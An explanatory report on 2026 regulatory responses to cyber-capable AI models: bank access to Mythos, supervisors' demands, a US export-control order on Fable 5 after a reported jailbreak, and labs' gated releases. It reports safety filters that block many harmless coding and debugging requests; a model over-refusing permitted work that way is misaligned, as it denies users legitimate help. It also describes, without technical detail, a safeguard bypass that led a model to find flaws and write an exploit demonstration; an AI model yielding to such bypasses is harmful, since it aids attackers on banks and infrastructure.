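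Bailey thought that even if nobody used AI maliciously, banks and their suppliers would have to patch their systems faster and more often, which could cause more errors and outages. Restricting access to a model doesn't remove this risk, and Project Glasswing probably adds to it in the short run by finding more flaws to patch.

Since a run takes time to develop, a bank that restores its services within hours can stop most of the chain of events. For this reason, financial authorities have put great weight on recovery. The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls that limit the "blast radius" of a breach, strong recovery plans and closer cooperation between countries.

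### Which banks got the model

JPMorgan was the only bank in the initial Glasswing group, according to S&P Global. Other large US banks soon got access. Goldman Sachs confirmed in April that it had the model, and Citigroup was using it for internal tests, according to an unnamed person cited in techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage.

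Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* that by late May, Morgan Stanley also had access to Mythos, and the big banks had set up secretive teams to work with it. After several weeks of testing, some of the early panic had given way to a long list of things to fix. This suggests that the model found real problems in the banks' systems and that the banks considered them fixable.

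UK banks were due to get Mythos next. On 16 April, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said they would have it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). It is less clear how many did. In July, Bailey wrote that access to the most powerful models was still restricted to trusted partners, and that he could not publish details of individual firms' use of AI tools. He accepted some restriction as an important part of managing the risk, but wanted more international cooperation because banks in different countries depend on each other.

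Euro-area banks waited much longer for access. On 29 April Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged EU authorities to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for it, Becker of Reuters reported. Euro-area finance ministers made the same demand in May, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). He argued that being without access made action more urgent, since attackers might soon have similar tools.

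Euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos in early July, despite Glasswing's expansion in June, according to Canepa of Reuters and Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The ESRB asked for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new models. It also warned that arrangements favouring certain countries or kinds of institution would fragment the EU's single market in finance.

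For shared software, the exclusion probably did less harm than the ministers' demands suggest, because a bank in Frankfurt gets the same patches for Windows or Linux as one in New York. By July, Mythos was also no longer the only model with such skills, as Bailey noted, and Epoch AI had found in its review that Mythos's lead over older models was much clearer in writing exploits than in discovering flaws. The exclusion did more harm for the programs that banks write for themselves, because nobody else can search that code for them. US banks had spent months checking theirs with Mythos, and an attacker who can choose between targets has reason to prefer a bank that has not done so.

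Japan's position is harder to establish. In May the news aggregator Allmind wrote in *ECB's Elderson urges euro area banks to quickly prepare for Mythos* that Japan's largest banks would soon get clearance to use the model. This is thin evidence, and it shows only that someone expected the banks to get clearance.

Smaller banks had less bargaining power than foreign governments did. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of US national banks, oversees 961 banks, 695 of which have less than $1 billion in assets (OCC, 2026). ICBA, which represents US community banks, took their concerns to Glasswing's members, the Treasury and the White House. It also set up a task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. An official at one Midwestern community bank told ProSight that the biggest banks had their own systems and resources to deal with the issue,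 and that community banks would probably approach it differently.

Access spread to regional banks. Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third's invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank's role* discusses one such case, but Fifth Third is far larger than any community bank. Since October, small banks have been able to apply directly through the Cyber Verification Program, but they may not gain much because most of them buy their main systems from outside companies and have few people who could act on a list of flaws. They would benefit more if those suppliers had the model and used it well. The OCC has the power to examine some of these suppliers.

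Poorer countries may be the most exposed. The IMF warned that attackers might target regions with weaker defences, and called for more information sharing and training to help those regions. It did not ask for access to the models. It also wrote that temporary containment was unlikely to replace durable defences.

### What authorities required

Between May and August, financial authorities published a good deal of advice and very few new obligations.

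| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Joint statement by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury | Faster repair of flaws, control of suppliers, readiness to recover | Guidance on existing rules |
| 22 May | Guidance from Japan's central bank and Financial Services Agency | Stronger defences, with work generally starting within about a month | Guidance |
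| 25 June | ESRB warning | Updated security; EU access to new models | Not binding |
| 7 July | ECB letter to the 110 banks it supervises directly | A detailed action plan by 31 October | Supervisory request based on binding EU law |
| 16 July | Joint statement by three US bank regulators | Nothing new from banks; safer handling of their data by examiners | Commitment by the regulators |
| 31 August | Letter to the G20 from the chair of the Financial Stability Board | Safe release of models; strong recovery plans at banks | Not binding |

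The ECB asked the most of banks. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asked the banks' chief executives for a plan with named responsibilities, resources and dates. Banks were to protect internet-connected systems first, speed up patching, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Over a longer period, they were to replace outdated technology. Buch also told them to promptly address weaknesses that earlier inspections had found.

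The letter's force comes from an existing EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which obliges financial firms to manage risks to their computer systems, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). Each bank's supervisors will discuss its plan with the bank and monitor its progress, so a bank could hardly ignore the request.

The UK authorities took a softer approach. Their statement, published by the FCA, covers mostly the same topics but sets no deadline, and a note at the end says it is not meant to introduce new expectations. The existing resilience rules do bind firms, so a bank that neglected the advice might still breach them.

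UK requirements may become tougher. In July the Bank of England found "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses, as quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. The Bank has announced a consultation on rules for managing cyber risk. Bailey wrote that it was also considering whether banks' most critical systems should meet a higher recovery standard. A bank might have to show that it could rebuild a system from empty machines in an isolated environment, or keep a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service.

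The UK can also regulate some shared suppliers directly once the Treasury designates them as critical third parties. In April, members of Parliament criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026. Bailey expected the first designations within days of his July letter. Designation may matter more for the mechanism described above than anything the authorities asked of banks, since a bank cannot patch its cloud provider's software.

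In May, a month and a half before the ECB's letter, Japan's central bank and Financial Services Agency warned that frontier AI could speed up the discovery of flaws, write exploits and lead to many patches in a short period. Their guidance gave firms much less time to begin than the ECB's letter did. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026) discussed the guidance again in December.

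The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies but has no power to bind them. It began collecting its members' information about Mythos in April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bailey, who chairs the board, then asked Anthropic to brief the members on the weaknesses the model had found, and Anthropic agreed, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. China is a member, as are several of the euro-area countries whose banks had no access, so a briefing could give the findings to authorities that Anthropic had not allowed to use the model.

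In his August letter to the G20, Bailey called the effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI and, in the words of the FSB's press release (2026), asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority". Financial supervisors can tell banks to prepare for attacks, but they have no authority over when an AI company releases a model. They have to rely on other parts of government, or on the companies, to control who gets the tools.

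### The pause in US examinations

The US regulators' most unusual step was to pause some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Noonan and colleagues reported on 20 May that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were doing this to give the banks time to strengthen their systems. The report relied on unnamed sources. The OCC declined to comment, and the Fed had no immediate comment. The sources said that examiners were still talking to the banks about cyber risks and that the delay did not mean less oversight. The OCC was meanwhile running its own trial of Mythos.

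The account is plausible because the ECB later publicly did something similar. Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on computer risks from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on their defences. The specialists who answer a supervisor's questions are often the same people who fix flaws.

Examinations also create a risk, because a supervisor's files on a bank's unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. To address this, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) now lets examiners read the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. The statement neither confirms nor rules out the earlier pause, but it says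 the agencies must have access to the sensitive material at all times during an examination.

In her June letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren objected to changes more lasting than the pause, which she did not mention. A rule that two regulators proposed in October 2025 would let examiners act against a cyber weakness only if it was likely to cause the bank material financial harm. Warren argued that this would be hard to show for a flaw that nobody had exploited yet. She also pointed to staff cuts among bank examiners and at the cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost almost a third of its workforce. She wrote that Bessent had responded to Mythos by meeting the banks and asking for access to the model, but had not changed course on the rule or the cuts.

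Her argument about the proposed rule is strong, because Glasswing is meant to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. A short pause in examinations is easier to defend, provided examiners later check what the banks did with the time.

### October's questions and Anthropic's appeal

By autumn, supervisors were asking about the banks' own AI as well as the attackers'. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026), published on 14 October, summarises a Reuters report on questioning in both the US and Europe, which cited six unnamed people. The Fed and two other US regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-built technology and whether they used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in their cyber defence. They also asked what limits banks put on the agents, whether people still made the key decisions, and how a bank would shut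 an agent down.

The questions about agents fill a gap in the regulators' framework for managing the risks of banks' models. When the regulators revised it earlier in the year, they explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). A supervisor's questions are not new rules, but a bank can often tell from them where rules may come next.

European supervisors focused mainly on recovery. UK supervisors wanted the largest banks to review backup systems fully separate from their main ones, which would bring one of the ideas in Bailey's July letter closer to a request. Two of the sources said the UK preferred working with the banks to setting new rules. Euro-area supervisors were asking banks to map where they used AI, including through suppliers, so that the banks could switch systems off and restart them safely. Banks that rely on AI agents for their defence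 need a plan for operating without them.

Regulators had a recent case in mind. Earlier that month, the security firm CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably hacked South Korean banks using a Chinese-built AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If that is right, the attacker did not need Mythos. Keeping the strongest model from criminals does not stop them from using the tools they already have.

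The IMF and World Bank met again in October, in Bangkok, and this time Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, spoke on a panel with senior officials from Switzerland's market regulator, Brazil's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. He said that voluntary measures by companies might not be enough for catastrophic risks and that governments needed rules they could enforce. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews reported his remarks in *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026).

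Sellitto also asked governments, technology companies and financial institutions to work together over the next 12 months to find and fix flaws. He argued that defenders still had some advantage because users had to pass identity checks before they could use some of the most capable AI. He did not predict a major attack at the end of the 12 months.

Sellitto's 12 months end about four months after the latest date by which Anthropic had expected many rivals to match Mythos Preview. His appeal is consistent with that forecast only if access restrictions on newer models give defenders a new head start, and banks would then need those newer models too.

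*IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) describes another panel, where Georgieva appeared with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that needed barriers to keep it from killing people if it left the track. Clark thought the situation was worse than that, and complained that his children's toys were more heavily regulated than the AI he worked on. He said that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions," though six months earlier Anthropic had decided for itself which bank would get Mythos first.

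## The US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. The US Commerce Department then ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so by Friday night it had cut off all Fable 5 customers. The government withdrew the order after 18 days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Such controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons.

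Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. It set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none found a universal jailbreak, but that the company expected someone eventually would.

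The government knew about the launch in advance, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had announced its plans to officials several times and met no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

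### From launch to shutdown

Amazon's report of a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the order. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials took Amazon's warning seriously because the company is a major investor in Anthropic, provides computing power for its models and was one of the original Glasswing partners. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials, who decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon after.

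On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or making it available to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

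| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, with cyber safeguards | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | The public, with an improved filter | The approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

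### Why everyone lost access

Under the order, a foreign national was anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included, for example, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle. A company can estimate from an internet address which country a user is in, but neither that address nor a payment card shows citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately and carried possible criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

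Business customers made the problem harder because a company may build a model into its own software, which then passes on requests from staff, contractors and automated agents. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to identify everyone with direct or indirect access to the models. This difficulty probably explains why Anthropic also suspended Mythos 5, although it had few users. Anthropic knew which organisations had the model, but could hardly confirm the citizenship of everyone who worked there.

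The order also applied to Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards that worried the government.

The shutdown gave officials what they had asked for by phone that afternoon. Export law deals with foreign countries and persons, so officials could not use it directly to take the models away from Americans. But Anthropic could obey the order only by turning the models off, which also cut off Americans. It is not known whether Lutnick planned this.

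### The legal basis

The order took the form of an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such a letter applies at once, without the public notice and comment period that a new export rule would normally involve. The department does not publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained this one and printed it on 16 June. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

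One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The same section provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contained twelve questions for him, with answers requested by 26 June.

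The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the act. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve a military-intelligence purpose there. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gives some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation is limited to particular countries, and the order also covered users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying the regulation that broadly.

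The letter also gave few reasons. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in it or explain what military intelligence would do with the models.

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the regulations cover, which is doubtful. The regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name that item. The Biden administration had written a rule to control model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Even that rule would have controlled only the weights, which ordinary users of Fable 5 never receive.

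When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export unless the provider also hands over the technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Lutnick's order treated remote use as an export but did not withdraw the opinions.

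To cover foreign nationals inside the US, the department also needed the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers, not its weights or code.

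The government could reply that access to a model leaks some of its technology if enough answers let a rival copy an ability. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. The Harvard essay argues against this reply by pointing to how the regulations treat object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can work back from object code to the source code, with difficulty, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the US is not a deemed export.

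Rozenshtein suggests an argument that avoids this problem. An individual answer, such as a working exploit, might itself count as technology if someone needs it to use equipment or software that the regulations control. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. This argument could justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning the whole model, including uses such as help with spreadsheets, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

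Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill had not become law by June. The bill and the three advisory opinions make remote access the weakest part of the government's case. The bill doesn't prove that the order was unlawful, though, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

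A broader rule might have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under a temporary control category, so that every developer would know which models were of concern. The Treasury already uses its emergency sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the Harvard essay finds those powers even less suitable, partly because the underlying statute protects the exchange of "informational materials".

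### The jailbreak and the replies to it

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

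Anthropic replied on the night of the order that the bypass was narrow. It said the bypass had led the model to a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. In a fuller account at the end of June, the company disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had by then repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

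These results are strong evidence that Amazon had obtained nothing special from Fable 5. They are weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have obtained with the same bypass. Anthropic also ran the tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to find the report harmless. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, came to a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

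Moussouris also signed an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort. Early signatories included Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 50 security leaders signed the letter on 14 June, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026), and the number later passed 100.

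The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders had lost their best models just as other AI tools, which attackers could use freely, were making it easier for hackers to exploit flaws. In their view, the bypass had unlocked ordinary code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They also thought it dangerous to hold back American models while China was advancing quickly.

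SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter's claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That claim was overstated. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview several months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. The signatories were right about the reported bypass, however, because other models could match what it produced. Some of them also had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia, one of the firms represented, was a Glasswing partner.

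### Whether the order protected anyone

The danger named in the order was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so on 12 June these services lost only whatever access they had gained by evading the block. They could still use Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, so the reported bypass added almost no risk.

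The order might still have prevented something worse than what Amazon reported. A narrow bypass can lead to a wider one, and the model behind the safeguards was unusually good at writing exploits. Officials who had known about the problem for less than a day could reasonably want the model offline while engineers investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the order did.

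Later evidence does not support the fear of a wider bypass. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department shut down a model whose existing safeguards its own experts rated highly.

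The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the Executive Brief's summary of that report, adds that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Solid evidence of such use would be the best argument for acting fast, though the group would still have gained little that it couldn't get elsewhere.

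The bypass was an even weaker reason for suspending Mythos 5. Its users were vetted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so they didn't need to bypass Fable 5's. During the suspension, they and allies abroad lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Nobody has measured how much this delayed repairs, but the delay was probably modest if partners could return to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

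R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the whole approach, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods with serial numbers. That objection holds for open-weight models, but a model that runs on a company's servers also has a chokepoint, because the company can cut off access. Anthropic did so worldwide within five hours of receiving the letter. The order failed as protection because it could not reach comparable models and because nationality is a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones.

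### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

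So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the aim is to know who is using a model, because the government had approved every organisation on the list. This approval process also gave the Commerce Department partial control over Anthropic's choice of partners, and the department published no criteria for its decisions.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition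 or provide for a hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, had represented a company that sued over the order, but the quoted text supports the firm's reading.

Anthropic said that under the arrangement it would give government testers earlier access, before a broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It continued to coordinate with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence.

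Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. On 12 June the company repeated that view but objected to the way the government had acted, because it wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic needed a licence ten days after an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

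Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find out about it. The first criterion in effect measures marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on it. An agreed scale might have prevented much of the June dispute. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so a government may want a say in setting the thresholds.

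### The cost of the new filter

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. It stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The June classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate, so the effect on legitimate users is unknown. Many users had complained even before the change that the filters were too broad. Anthropic later loosened its separate biology filter after finding ways to let through more harmless requests, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

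If the blocked behaviour was as ordinary as Anthropic and the security leaders said, the filter mostly inconveniences defenders. An attacker can get the same help from another model, while a programmer who asks Fable 5 to check some code may get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic accepted this drawback to end a shutdown that was much worse for its users.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. It also employed developers who worked remotely from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from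 enforcing it.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control classification covered cloud access to a model. It also said that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the law on emergency sanctions protects. Independent lawyers were making similar arguments about the act and cloud access, so the government would have had to defend the weakest part of its case.

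Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export. The government can claim again that it is, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on. Short orders are hard to challenge because the harm tends to end before a judge can decide.

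### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

No other AI company is known to have received such a letter. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Epoch AI's findings on exploit writing give this some support. A bypass may well matter more on a stronger model, although Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter. What the bypass produced was available from models that the government did not restrict. The four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

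Suspicion of the government's motives came from a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

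Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's measures. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In a separate case in Washington about a different rule, a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

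The California ruling is good evidence that one part of the government had punished Anthropic for its views, but it doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted in June. The complaint that led to the order came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and several other companies had also called officials. The department lifted the order within three weeks, and an administration that wanted to harm the company could have kept it in place much longer.

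OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June because the government asked it to, so the administration was holding back both rivals. It issued an order only to Anthropic, which had refused a request to withdraw its model. That refusal may explain the different treatment at least as well as a grudge against Anthropic does.

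## How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released or held back later models

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI expanded a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI asked them to prove who they were and said it wanted to admit thousands, whereas Anthropic had picked about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing. By the end of November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each held back at least one newer model, in one case for less than two weeks and in another with no plan to release it.

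| Model | Date in 2026 | Who had it first | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | 14 April | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Verified defenders could apply |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June | About 20 companies | General release on 9 July |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Reported 14 August | Anthropic's own staff | No plans for release at that time |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Some organisations, for defensive uses | Stronger cyber functions in stages |
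| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Paying customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 5 November | A small number of approved customers | Wider access for trusted defenders |

### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February, two months before Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. The same request could come from someone who maintains the code or someone who wants to break into it. A filter that refuses both hinders a lot of honest work, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking.

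Individuals join OpenAI's cybersecurity program through an automated identity check, and a company can request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI compares its approach to the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients, and wants to automate more of the process.

A user who passes gets OpenAI's existing models with safeguards that interfere less with dual-use security work, such as teaching, defensive programming and looking for vulnerabilities. Members can ask for a higher tier by providing further evidence that they are defenders. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often and which can also analyse compiled programs for flaws and malware without the source code. Because this model is more permissive, OpenAI limited its first release to vetted security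 vendors, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

Verified users still have to follow OpenAI's rules, which forbid stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity. They work only if OpenAI can see the requests, so it may restrict the permissive models for customers whose contracts stop it from keeping any data. It may also restrict them for people who use another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the work is for.

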